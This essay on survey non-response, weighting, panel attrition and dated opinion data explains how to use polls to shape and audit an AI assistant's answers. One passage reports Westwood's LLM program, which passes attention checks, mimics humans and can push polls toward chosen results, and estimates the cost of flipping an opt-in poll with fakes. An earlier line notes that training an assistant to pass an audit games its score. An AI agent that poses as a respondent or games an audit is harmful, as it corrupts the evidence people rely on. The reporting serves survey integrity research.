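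Developers can use surveys to decide which views an answer includes, even though popularity doesn't make a view right, because including a view doesn't endorse it. Surveys work better for adding views than for removing them. Only a tiny part of the public has been wrongly convicted of murder, so a concern that mattered mainly to those people might never reach 10% in a national survey, but an answer about executions should still mention wrongful convictions. Developers also need limits that don't come from the survey, so that they can exclude popular views that the evidence shows are false or that support cruelty in violation of basic rights.

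Comparing an assistant's answers with a public opinion survey can serve as an audit, helping people find leanings the developer may have missed. Suppose an assistant forced to choose picks "abolish" 95% of the time, in a country where 40% of people would. The gap doesn't prove that the assistant is wrong, but the developer should be able to explain it. It might come from training data, raters who mostly shared one view, or the wording of the question. The same gap on whether humans cause global warming would need no correction, because the evidence that they do explains it. An audit stops being useful if the developer trains the assistant to pass it, since the score can then improve without any change in the assistant's ordinary conversations.

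The three uses need different amounts of accuracy. When opinion is split almost 50–50, a two-point error can reverse the majority's answer, but it makes little difference to an audit that finds a 55-point gap. A guide that includes every view with more than 10% support only requires knowing whether each view is above that threshold. This is easy to determine for a view with 40% support and much harder for one near 10%, especially if the people who hold it seldom answer surveys.

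## Survey non-response and what weighting can repair

The surveys behind OpinionQA come from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a probability panel, which means that Pew picks its members by random sampling and surveys them repeatedly. It is one of the better sources on US public opinion, yet only about 3% of the people Pew tries to recruit end up answering a given survey.

### How 1,000 invitations become 33 answers

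Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* describes the wave of August 24–30, 2026. Pew recruits new members by mailing a letter with a small reward to a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address list. In each household, it asks for the adult with the next birthday. Most people drop out at the first step.

| Step | Share who take it | People left out of 1,000 |
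|---|---|---|
| Answer the recruitment survey | 12% | 120 |
| Agree to join the panel | 74% | 89 |
| Are still active when the August wave begins | 40% | 36 |
| Answer the August survey | 92% | 33 |

The cumulative response rate is the product of the four shares:

0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.92 = 0.033

Pew rounds this to 3%. The shares combine recruitment drives from many years, so no real batch of 1,000 letters had exactly these results. The 92% figure is the most likely to mislead, because it covers only the last step, in which 5,166 of 5,602 invited panelists answered. Most of the loss is unit non-response, where a person doesn't take part at all, though the panel has also lost 60% of the people who once agreed to join.

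Other probability panels also fail to recruit most of the people they approach. *The power of online panel paradata to predict unit nonresponse* (Kocar and Biddle, 2022) describes an Australian panel with a recruitment rate of 21.1%, where 77.7% of recruits went on to complete a profile. About 16% of those approached therefore completed a profile, compared with about 9% who joined Pew's panel, although the two organizations count slightly differently.

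Pew gives the August wave a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points either way. This measures luck in the draw. Had Pew picked a different random set of people, the results would have come out a little different, and the margin describes how much. For a simple random sample of 5,166 people and an evenly split question, it would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,166) = 0.014

or 1.4 points, and unequal weights widen it to 1.6. The response rate appears nowhere in this formula. In the wave of May and June 2026, Pew Research Center got 9,750 answers, nearly twice as many, and the margin fell to 1.4 points. The cumulative response rate was still 3%. Pew labels the margin correctly and warns that other practical difficulties can add error, but a reader who sees "plus or minus 1.6" could easily take it for the total error.

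### How non-response biases a result

Non-response would be harmless if people's opinions had nothing to do with whether they answer. Let y be 1 for someone who holds a view and 0 for someone who doesn't, and let p be that person's chance of responding. In a large survey, the bias is

bias = Cov(p, y) / p̄

where p̄ is the average chance of responding. The covariance, Cov(p, y), is positive if people who hold the view are more likely to respond, and zero if the two are unrelated.

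Suppose half the public would keep the death penalty. Supporters respond at a rate of 3.6% and everyone else at 2.4%, so the average is 3%. The covariance is the average of p times y, minus the product of their averages:

Cov(p, y) = 0.5 × 0.036 − 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.003

bias = 0.003 / 0.03 = 0.10

The survey therefore reports 60% support instead of 50%. If Pew approached 100,000 people, 1,800 of the 50,000 supporters and 1,200 of the 50,000 others would answer, so supporters would make up 60% of the 3,000 respondents. An assistant that gave the survey majority's answer would tell everyone to keep the death penalty, even though the public was evenly divided.

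A given gap in response rates between two groups biases a survey more when the overall rate is low. Suppose the public is evenly split on a question, and 3.6% of supporters respond but only 2.4% of opponents do. The survey would report 60% support. If the average rate were 30% and the gap were still 1.2 points (30.6% against 29.4%), it would report 51%. But if the rates were 36% and 24%, it would report 60% again, despite getting ten times as many answers. The bias depends on the ratio between the two groups' chances of responding, and a pollster can't observe that ratio without knowing what the people who didn't respond think.

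It is possible to work out what the answers establish with no assumption about the silent people. With a 3% response rate and 60% support among respondents,

true share = 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × u

where u is support among everyone who didn't respond. If u is 0, the true share is 1.8%. If u is 1, it is 98.8%. A bigger sample with the same response rate would leave these bounds where they are.

Support of 1.8% is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about non-respondents, because the survey data alone are consistent with it. If a pollster assumes that support among non-respondents is within ten points of support among respondents, the true share lies between 50.3% and 69.7%. Even this fairly generous assumption only just preserves the majority.

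Non-response also matters to a developer who uses a survey to identify and include every view with more than 10% support. If 10% of respondents hold a view, its true support is about 7% if the people who hold it were one and a half times as likely to respond as other people, and about 14% if they were two thirds as likely.

### How weighting works

Pollsters don't leave the results as they come in. They use weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. These figures are invented:

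| | Share of adults | Share of respondents | Weight | Would keep the death penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a degree | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 40% |
| No degree | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 65% |

Each group's weight is its share of adults divided by its share of respondents. Suppose one group makes up 60% of respondents but 40% of adults, and a second group makes up the rest. A policy is supported by 40% of respondents in the first group and 65% in the second. Without weights, overall support is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 65% = 50%. With them, it is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 65% = 55%. The weighted figure is correct if support among each group's respondents matches support among the rest of that group.

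Pew Research Center weights its surveys in stages. Every panelist starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of recruitment, so someone with half the usual chance counts double. Pew then adjusts the weights of the whole panel to match its population benchmarks, which is meant to correct for people who ignored the recruitment survey or later left the panel. In August it had invited all its Asian American panelists, to get enough of them to analyze separately, so it had to scale their weights back down. Finally, it adjusted the weights again so that the people who answered matched the benchmarks, and trimmed the most extreme 1% of weights at each end. Trimming keeps a few people from swinging the results, but it makes the sample match the benchmarks slightly less closely.

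The August benchmarks were:

| What Pew matches | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, education, and race and ethnicity, in various combinations; birthplace (for Hispanic and Asian Americans); years lived in the US; region and metropolitan status | American Community Survey, 2024 |
| Volunteering | A supplement to the Current Population Survey, 2023 |
| Internet use and religious affiliation | National Public Opinion Reference Survey, 2025 |
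| Party affiliation by age and by race and ethnicity | National Public Opinion Reference Survey, 2026 |
| Turnout and vote choice in 2024 | Official results and a University of Florida estimate of turnout |

Weighting on volunteering makes sense because people who volunteer for charities are probably also more willing to answer surveys. The vote benchmark is the most useful one for political questions. Pew uses a national voter registry to check whether panelists who say they voted did so, and if too few Trump voters answer, it gives each of them more weight. The targets for party and religion are weaker because they come from another Pew survey, which people can also ignore.

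Weighting divides people into groups called cells, such as women with degrees, and assumes that within each cell the people who answer are like the people who don't. In the earlier example, the public is evenly divided on the death penalty. If people with degrees and people without are each evenly divided too, and in both groups supporters respond at 3.6% and others at 2.4%, the survey will find 60% support in each group. Any weighted average of 60% and 60% is 60%, so no choice of weights for these groups can recover the true figure of 50%.

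Weighting to more benchmarks helps only if they capture whatever links people's opinions to their willingness to respond. Someone who distrusts institutions might throw away a letter from a research center and also distrust the courts to impose the death penalty. Pew has a target for the share of all adults who voted for Trump, but none for the share who distrust institutions. If conservatives who enjoy surveys differ from those who refuse them, giving more weight to the conservatives who respond does little to represent those who don't.

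### Why 250,000 answers can be worth fewer than ten

A natural response is to collect more answers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why this can fail, using an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population whose answers the survey recorded. The standard deviation σ measures how much opinions vary, and is 0.5 when the public splits evenly on a yes-or-no question. The last factor, ρ, is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether the survey recorded it.

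Meng's formula is closely related to the one for non-response bias. The error equals the covariance between people's opinions and whether they were recorded, divided by f, the share recorded. That covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by two standard deviations, σ for opinion and √(f(1 − f)) for being recorded, which is a yes-or-no variable. Dividing ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ by f gives the formula. It holds however the sample came about, as long as people reported their opinions truthfully.

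In the death penalty example, f is 3% of the people approached and the error is ten points, so

ρ = 0.10 / (√(0.97 / 0.03) × 0.5) = 0.035

Most researchers would dismiss a correlation that small as nothing.

Meng estimated an even smaller one for the 2016 US presidential election. In a large election study, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and having an answer recorded at all was about −0.005. Meng applied it to an imagined survey of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. The error would be

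0.005 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.5 = 0.025

which means that the survey would understate Trump's support by 2.5 points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a typical error of 0.5 / √400, also 0.025, so the 2.3 million answers are worth about 400. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers would be less than a tenth of a point, giving great confidence in a wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

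Random sampling with full response avoids the problem by keeping ρ to around 1/√N for a population of N people. For 230 million eligible voters, that is about 0.00007, roughly 75 times smaller than Meng's estimate. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred.

Size does help when the sample covers most of the population. One question that prompted the paper was whether to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or a dataset covering 80% of the population without random sampling. By the formula, the small survey's error would be about 26 times as large if both had the same ρ, so the big dataset is worse only if its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. An AI company that polled its users inside its app might collect two million answers in a day, but that would still be less than 1% of US adults, and the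 respondents would have chosen themselves.

Researchers can rarely measure ρ, because they need to know the true answer to do so. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's count with three surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

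| Survey | Answers each time | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 | 17 points |
| Census Bureau's Household Pulse | About 75,000 | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 | 4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% confidence interval contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's weekly estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. Even if the CDC's count was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's estimate was still 14 to 20 points too high and the Census Bureau's was 11 to 17 points too high.

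The Facebook survey's weights covered age and gender but not education or race. Even after weighting, people without a four-year degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points, and in the surveys those people were less likely to report a vaccination. The Census Bureau's survey is more worrying because it did weight on education and race, and its vaccination estimate was still off by 14 points. It had also started from a random sample of addresses, though only those with an email address or phone number on file. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics or living in a rural area made the difference, but neither survey asked about party, so they couldn't check.

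Applying the Facebook survey's cruder weights to a March 2021 wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey raised its overestimate by 1 point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high. Most of Axios–Ipsos's greater accuracy therefore came from how Ipsos recruited people, which included mailing a random sample of addresses and lending tablets to members without internet access.

The Census Bureau's assessment of its own survey was more optimistic. *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023* reports that fewer than 10% of people responded, but that the assessment found weighting had removed most of the resulting bias. Both findings could be right if weighting corrected the bias in the characteristics the Bureau could check and vaccination wasn't one of them.

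The pattern also appeared in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the Facebook-based survey there, with a median of 25,000 answers, overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 points. A smaller survey, with a median of 2,700, was off by 14. But 14 points is still a large error, and being small doesn't make a survey accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium online surveys in the United States, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure.

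Surveys of opinion on the death penalty can't be checked against an official count like the CDC's. Bradley and colleagues point out that a survey found to be wrong on a question that can be checked may also be wrong on its other questions, and that people who use it should give reasons for trusting those other results.

### Why the damage may be small

Vaccination may be an unusually bad case, and there is evidence that low response rates often do little harm. A 2008 review by Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva of 59 studies that measured non-response bias, as described by the US National Academies, found very little correlation between a survey's non-response rate and its bias. The bias formula explains how this can happen, since a survey that 10% of people answer has no bias on a question if those people are typical on it, while one that 60% answer can be badly off if they aren't.

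This finding also means that a high response rate doesn't guarantee low bias. The studies date from a time when response rates well above 3% were normal, so they don't directly test a survey like Pew's. Kocar and Biddle agree that the link between response rate and bias is "weak at best", but add that high non-response typically signals a greater risk of bias.

Pew has a more direct defense, prompted by an industry-wide embarrassment. Chen (2021) reports in *Pre-election polls in 2020 had the largest errors in 40 years* that polls in the two weeks before the 2020 US presidential election overstated Joe Biden's support by 3.9 points. If pollsters had missed Trump voters, their figures on immigration or climate change might be wrong too.

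Keeter, Hatley and colleagues (2021), in *What 2020's Election Poll Errors Tell Us*, tested this by weighting the same answers to 48 questions from nine American Trends Panel surveys in two ways. They could do so because Pew had asked panelists after the election how they voted. In the balanced version, Biden led by 4.4 points, his actual margin, and non-voters were evenly split between the parties. In the tilted version, he led by 12 points, as in the most lopsided national poll from a major news organization late in the campaign, and Democrats led by 10 points among non-voters.

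The tilt changed the answers by less than one percentage point on average and never by more than three. The share who believed the US had controlled the coronavirus as well as it could was 38% in the balanced version and 35% in the tilted one. Views on immigration's impact and on the size of government moved by two points.

Replacing a few people can change a candidate's lead a lot. Cutting a 12-point lead to 4.4 points means replacing 38 of the leader's supporters in every 1,000 voters with supporters of the other candidate. This changes support for a position on an issue by less, because partisans agree about issues far less than they agree about candidates. If 90% of one side and 10% of the other hold a view, its support changes by 0.038 × 0.8, or 3 points. If the two sides split 60% and 40%, the change is less than one point.

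Errors that small would rarely change what a developer learns from an audit.

But the simulation works by counting the panel's own Trump voters more or less heavily. Keeter and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss the effect if, for example, believers in the QAnon conspiracy theories were much more common among Trump voters in general than among those in the panel. The simulation measures only the error from having too few Republicans. Pew now weights its surveys to the 2024 election result, which should largely fix that shortage, but the simulation couldn't test the error that remains when the panel's Republicans differ from Republicans in general.

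A carefully run panel is probably within a few percentage points of the public's actual views on most political issues. Larger errors are most likely on questions related to whatever makes people answer surveys, such as trust in institutions or interest in politics. Questions about AI companies might well be among these.

### Opt-in samples and AI-generated answers

Many cheaper surveys use opt-in samples, whose members volunteered through online ads, sign-up pages or email lists. The pollster didn't draw them at random, so it doesn't know each person's chance of selection and can't calculate a base weight. Weighting can still make an opt-in sample match the population on age or education, but the pollster has to assume that the volunteers in each group resemble everyone else in it. The polling firm Langer Research (2026) concludes that such adjustments don't consistently improve accuracy,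 citing eight studies, including Bradley and colleagues'.

Opt-in surveys usually pay a small reward, so they also attract some people who rush through as many as they can without really answering the questions. Pew Research Center (2026) calls these people bogus respondents and considers panels like its own generally immune to them. In its August wave, Pew removed only three people for careless answering.

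The payments explain much of the difference. In Pew Research Center's hypothetical example, someone with five AI-run accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. Members of the American Trends Panel have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month and earn about $11 per survey, so a cheat would make about $22 a month.

Bogus answers do the most harm to estimates of rare opinions. Suppose 8% of real respondents hold a view, but 10% of the sample is bogus and picks "yes" half the time. The survey reports

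0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 50% = 12.2%

and a view that should have missed a developer's 10% threshold passes it. Weighting can make this worse. Pew Research Center notes that bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, and in its 2023 comparison, opt-in samples' errors for those groups were nearly twice as large as for the general population. If a survey is short of young people, the pollster will give extra weight to anyone who claims to be young, including the fakes.

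Some of these errors reach the news. Meneses's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making* describes the withdrawal of a widely publicized 2024 survey that had seemed to show rising church attendance in Britain. NORC's literature review *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) gives an estimated fraud rate of 15–30% in market research.

Until recently, pollsters could catch many fake respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. It gives OpenAI's o4-mini model an invented age, income, state and education level, and records its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. When a question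 told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. Its operator could also instruct it to push a poll toward a chosen result.

Westwood showed that this was possible, not that it was common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members' devices and past behavior. One coauthor works for Prolific, which supplies opt-in samples, and another used to advise it.

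Estimates of how often AI agents answer online surveys vary widely by platform. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. They kept the five tests that best separated the two groups. Only 2.4% of the people they watched failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics's panel and 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Failing a test doesn't prove that an AI answered, since a person who pastes in text can fail too.

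Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes an earlier study that found much less. Prolific's own detection tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study, which used only participants with high approval ratings, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. Even so, both studies found by far the highest rate on MTurk, so where a survey recruits its respondents seems to matter more than whether it is online.

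Zhang and colleagues asked survey respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among the verified humans. When they removed the suspect answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the verified humans' average.

People can also use a chatbot to help with their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Chatbot use matters less for multiple-choice questions like OpinionQA's, but a developer who asked people to describe their views on the death penalty in their own words might get some of those views from its own model.

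Zhang and colleagues think sophisticated fake respondents are still rare, partly because they are unprofitable. Their tests caught every fully autonomous agent that ran on an improved version of Westwood's instructions. One agent escaped detection every time, but its designer knew all the tests in advance, and each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1.

That reasoning applies to people who want the reward, but someone who wanted to change the poll that a popular assistant follows would accept losing money on each answer. Suppose that 52% of the public would keep the death penalty and 48% would abolish it, and that 50 of the 1,000 answers in an opt-in poll are fakes that all choose "abolish". Support for keeping it falls to 0.95 × 52%, or 49.4%, so the poll shows a majority for abolition. At $6.23 each, the fakes would cost about $310. Doing the same to Pew's August wave would take about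 260 of its actual panelists, because people can join the panel only after receiving a letter at a randomly chosen address.

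## People who leave survey panels

Pew selects people for its panel at random and invites them by letter, but members can leave whenever they like. Survey researchers call the loss of members over time panel attrition. *Confronting 2016 and 2020 Polling Limitations* (Kennedy, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual causes, which are that members get busy or lose interest, lose touch when their contact details change, become too ill to take part, die, or are removed by the panel's managers. Most people who leave Pew's panel stop answering, and Pew removes them after they miss several surveys in a row.

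Over the years this adds up to a large share of the people who joined:

| Recruited in | Joined | Still active in late 2020 | Share still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5,338 | 2,187 | 41% |
| 2015 | 2,976 | 1,245 | 42% |
| 2017 | 1,628 | 622 | 38% |
| 2018 | 8,778 | 5,906 | 67% |
| 2019 | 4,720 | 2,334 | 49% |
| 2020 | 1,636 | 1,274 | 78% |
| All years | 25,076 | 13,568 | 54% |

The panel had lost half of its 2019 recruits in about a year but only a third of its 2018 recruits in two years, so time alone doesn't explain the differences.

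### Why a high response rate can mislead

In July 2021, Pew Research Center invited 11,692 panelists to a survey on political values, and 10,221 answered. Its *Methodology* (2021) gives the response rate as 87% and the cumulative response rate as 3%. The 87% leaves out former members because Pew no longer invites them.

Removing silent members from a panel raises its response rate. Suppose a panel has 1,000 members, of whom 800 answer every survey and 200 never do. Its response rate is 80%. If the managers remove 150 of the silent members, the rate rises to 94%, although the same 800 people give the same answers.

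Attrition biases the results when people with different opinions leave at different rates. Suppose a new panel of 1,000 is evenly split on the death penalty. Over five years, 30% of the supporters and 50% of the opponents leave, so 350 supporters and 250 opponents remain. If 90% of each group answers the next survey, 315 supporters and 225 opponents will respond, and the result will be 58% support. The response rate would look excellent even though the result is eight points too high. Weighting can correct the error only if it accounts for whatever made the opponents leave.

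### Pew's check on its own panel

Kennedy and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in Pew's panel after 88% of final national polls in 2016 and 93% in 2020 overstated support for the Democratic presidential candidate. Pew wanted to know whether it was recruiting too few Republicans, losing too many, or both.

To measure losses, the researchers checked how many of the 4,183 panelists who had answered a survey after the 2016 election were still taking surveys in 2020. Overall, 22% had left. The loss was 22% among Trump voters and 19% among people who had voted for someone else, so people who hadn't voted must have left at a higher rate than either group.

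The gap between Trump's voters and his opponents' voters is small. If Trump and his opponents had each had half of the panel's voters in 2016, these losses would have cut his share to 49.1% by 2020. The gap disappeared when the researchers took age, race and education into account. Younger people and people with less education were more likely to leave, whoever they had voted for. Pew weights its surveys on all three characteristics, so it can correct for most of the difference.

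Recruitment was harder to check, because no list records every adult's politics. The researchers instead looked at how the precincts (the smallest voting districts) containing the 16,001 addresses Pew sampled in 2020 had voted in 2016, leaving out states without usable data. In the tenth of precincts that most favored Trump, 9% of households joined the panel, compared with 8% in the tenth that least favored him and 11% in the rest. After adjusting for local wealth, education and race, the researchers still found slightly lower joining rates where Trump had done better.

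A neighborhood's vote is only a rough guide to the politics of the person who opens the letter. Where the researchers could match addresses to party registrations, 12% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats had joined the panel, a difference that is not statistically significant.

The share of Pew's recruits who were Republican or leaned Republican fell from 45% in 2015 to 40% in 2018 and 38% in 2020. Pew switched from recruiting by phone to recruiting by mail in 2018, which may explain part of the fall. A loss of support for the party probably doesn't explain it, since other surveys showed that support holding steady. Republicans may also have become less willing to take surveys, though the evidence for that was mixed. After weighting, the Republican share in Pew's surveys stayed between 42% and 45%, but Pew had to adjust the data more each year to keep it there.

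### Retiring 2,500 people

Pew's most drastic remedy was to stop surveying about 2,500 of its roughly 13,500 active panelists in spring 2021. It chose them from people whose weight in the full panel was 0.5 or less, meaning the panel had at least twice as many people like them as it should. It kept anyone who was hard to replace: Spanish speakers, people using tablets supplied by Pew, those aged 18–24, and those with no education beyond high school. It also kept everyone who had supported Trump in 2020.

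That left about 3,800 candidates for retirement, and the panel's political balance depended heavily on how many Pew retired. Biden had won the election by four points. Retiring 2,000 people would have left him nine points ahead among the remaining panelists, before weighting. Retiring 2,525 gave the correct margin, and retiring all the candidates would have put Trump ahead by 11 points.

Pew also began weighting its panel data to match a new yearly survey that people could answer on paper, and recruited several hundred people who had answered an earlier survey by mail. It rewrote its recruitment materials and tested a phone line that panelists could call to take a recorded survey.

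Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that these measures might overcorrect and leave the panel with too many Republicans, but they thought doing too little was the greater risk. Overcorrection seems a minor worry for published results, because Pew still weights its surveys by party. When the researchers removed the retired panelists from two earlier surveys and reweighted the rest, the results changed by less than one percentage point on average. For example, the share who thought claims of voter fraud had received too little attention rose from 31% to 32%.

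A more serious limitation is that removing Democrats from the panel doesn't bring in any new Republicans, so the panel still lacks Republicans who throw the invitation letter away. Only the efforts to reach people by mail and phone address this gap.

### Who stays in other panels

The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, interviews people before an election and again afterwards. *The Politics of Survey Participation* (Thornton and Dejesus Lina, 2026) uses data on 22,112 people from ten elections between 1980 and 2016 to examine who completed the second interview.

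People who were interested in the campaign were more likely to return. Those who planned not to vote were less likely to return, and made up 30% of the dropouts but 23% of those who stayed. People with extreme views were not more likely to stay. On a scale from 0 to 3 of how extreme their positions were on issues such as health insurance and defense spending, those who returned averaged 1.43 and those who didn't averaged 1.52. Strong partisans were more likely to return in the 1980s, but that difference faded.

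Thornton and Dejesus Lina also studied two groups that the ANES tried to interview again four years later, one from 2000 and one from 2016. Interest in politics again predicted who returned, but extremity and partisanship did not. In the 2016 group, though, the odds of returning were about 1.6 times as high for people who had planned to vote for the losing candidate as for people who had planned to vote for Trump, who won. The analysis adjusted for age, race and sex but not education, which had helped explain the similar gap in Pew's panel.

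The direction of the bias can also change over time. Thornton and Dejesus Lina cite a 2011 study by Kristen Olson and Lindsey Witt, which found that Republicans and older, white and more educated people became relatively more likely to stay in the ANES between 1964 and 2004. So a correction that suits one decade may be wrong for another.

The steady loss of panel members who care little about politics probably matters more for an assistant's default than the loss of either party's voters. Pew's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) sorts Americans into nine groups by their political values. One of them, the "Tuned-Out Middle", has exceptionally little interest in politics and makes up 9% of the public. But that estimate comes from Pew's panel, which such people are presumably the least likely to join or stay in, so the true figure could well be higher. A reference distribution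 built from such a panel may make the public look more decided about the death penalty than it is.

Panelists' characteristics only partly explain who leaves. Frankel and Hillygus (2014), in *Looking Beyond Demographics*, compared an online ANES panel with a face-to-face panel from the General Social Survey, another long-running US study. In both, people's experience of earlier surveys helped predict who dropped out, even after controlling for demographics, but different aspects of that experience mattered in each panel.

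In *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel*, Kostadintcheva, Kuha and Sturgis (2025) used 34 surveys from a British panel to study when members first missed a survey. Missing one doesn't always mean leaving for good, but this panel removes anyone who misses six in a row. The chance of a first miss was highest at the early invitations. About half of the members ignored their first invitation, and 28% of those who answered it missed the next. The chance eventually fell below 10% per invitation.

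For people who had answered their first two invitations, the researchers estimated the chance of missing the third:

| Comparison | Lower chance | Higher chance |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed all of the previous survey, or did not | 15% | 20% |
| Previous survey under 30 days ago, or over 112 | 15% | 19% |
| Most conscientious, or least | 15% | 21% |
| Least agreeable, or most | 13% | 17% |
| Least extraverted, or most | 13% | 15% |

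Members were also more likely to miss a survey if the previous one had taken the typical respondent 27 minutes rather than 8. But members who personally spent longer on a survey were more likely to take the next one, probably because they were more engaged.

Panel managers can shorten surveys and send invitations more regularly, but they can't do much about personality. They also can't easily weight for it, because official statistics cover traits like education but not conscientiousness. Dropout linked to personality would bias a poll on the death penalty only if conscientious people, for instance, held different views on it from otherwise similar people. Kostadintcheva and colleagues didn't test that, and earlier studies had conflicting results on whether agreeable people are more or less likely to drop out.

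### How surveys can change the people who stay

People who stay in a panel for years may become less typical of the public because they keep taking surveys. Someone who has to give an opinion on the death penalty every year may start reading about it. Researchers call this panel conditioning. By October 2020, the people Pew recruited in 2014 had taken an average of 58 surveys.

In *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021) ran an experiment to look for panel conditioning in Pew's panel. After a November 2019 survey about the news, they asked 1,000 randomly chosen panelists no more questions on the subject for 11 months and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. In August 2020 they surveyed both groups again, along with new recruits.

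Half of the panelists who received more of the questions said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of those who had been given a break. If the questions had made people more interested, the first group should have reported following politics more closely, not less. Amaya and colleagues think people probably stopped exaggerating how closely they followed politics as they came to trust Pew. Tired panelists rushing through the survey could produce the same pattern, though the researchers consider that less likely.

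In 20 comparisons over several years, long-standing panel members were never significantly more or less likely than newer recruits to identify with a major party. They were somewhat more likely to be registered to vote, so joining the panel may have led a few people to register. Official voting records showed no lasting effect on whether panelists voted.

These results are reassuring, particularly because Pew's staff chose the six measures they thought conditioning was most likely to affect. But the measures covered news habits, political activity and party loyalty, not opinions on policy, and a view on an unfamiliar issue may change more easily than loyalty to a party.

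The study also found that the panel overrepresented registered voters, a bias that conditioning didn't cause. In 2018, between 76% and 82% of eligible panelists were registered to vote, even after weighting, while the Census Bureau's figure for citizens was 67%. The Bureau counts people who didn't answer the question as unregistered, which exaggerates the gap, but Amaya and colleagues concluded that the weights had not fully corrected the bias.

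### Old answers in AI datasets

A polling organization can recruit new members and ask its questions again. A dataset made from old waves keeps both the members and the opinions of the time. This is the case with OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues took its 15 waves from these dates:

| Year | Topics and dates |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Guns (April 4–18); automation and driverless vehicles (May 1–15); views on gender (September 14–28) |
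| 2018 | Community types and sexual harassment (February 26–March 11); biomedical and food issues (April 26–May 6); gender and leadership (June 19–July 2); America in 2050 (December 10–23) |
| 2019 | Trust in science (January 7–21); race (January 22–February 5); misinformation (February 19–March 4); privacy and surveillance (June 3–17); relationships and family (June 25–July 8); economic inequality (September 16–29) |
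| 2021 | Global attitudes (February 2–7); political views (July 8–18) |

All but the last wave came before Pew retired its 2,500 panelists, but that probably matters little because the retirement changed Pew's results only slightly. The age of the opinions matters more. Pew asked the questions on race, for example, more than a year before the murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed.

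Opinion on transgender issues has moved since the last wave, which asked whether greater acceptance of transgender people was good for society. AllSides' *Deep partisan divide on whether greater acceptance of transgender people is good* (2022) reports that 38% said it was good, 32% bad and 29% neither. The polling company Gallup has tracked whether people think changing one's gender is morally acceptable. RealClearPolling's *Support for LGBTQ Issues Falls From Biden-Era High* reports that 46% said yes in 2021 and 38% in 2026.

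If everyone who didn't say yes counts as a no, a model that matched the public of 2026 exactly would be eight points away from the public of 2021, so its alignment score against the 2021 data would be 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. A model that matched the 2021 public would score a perfect 1. A developer who trained for the higher score would move the assistant away from current opinion.

Opinion can change much more within a group than in the whole population. Gayety's *Support for same-sex marriage and transgender rights has declined, new poll finds* reports that in Gallup's surveys, support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 2022 and 2023 to 65% in 2026 among all Americans, but from 55% in 2022 to 37% among Republicans. An assistant relying on the 2022 figure would say that most Republicans support same-sex marriage, when a clear majority now do not.

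The date of a survey can also affect how representative a model looks. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with successive waves of the World Values Survey, and both models matched the latest wave better than earlier ones. The comparison covered only countries whose opinions the models already matched well.

Researchers still use the old waves. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) describes OpinionQA as a popular dataset for simulating people's answers and for work on pluralistic alignment. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulating surveys, compares models with Pew waves from 2018 and 2021. The age of the answers may not matter much for testing whether a model can reproduce them, but it matters a great deal for judging whether an assistant reflects the public today.

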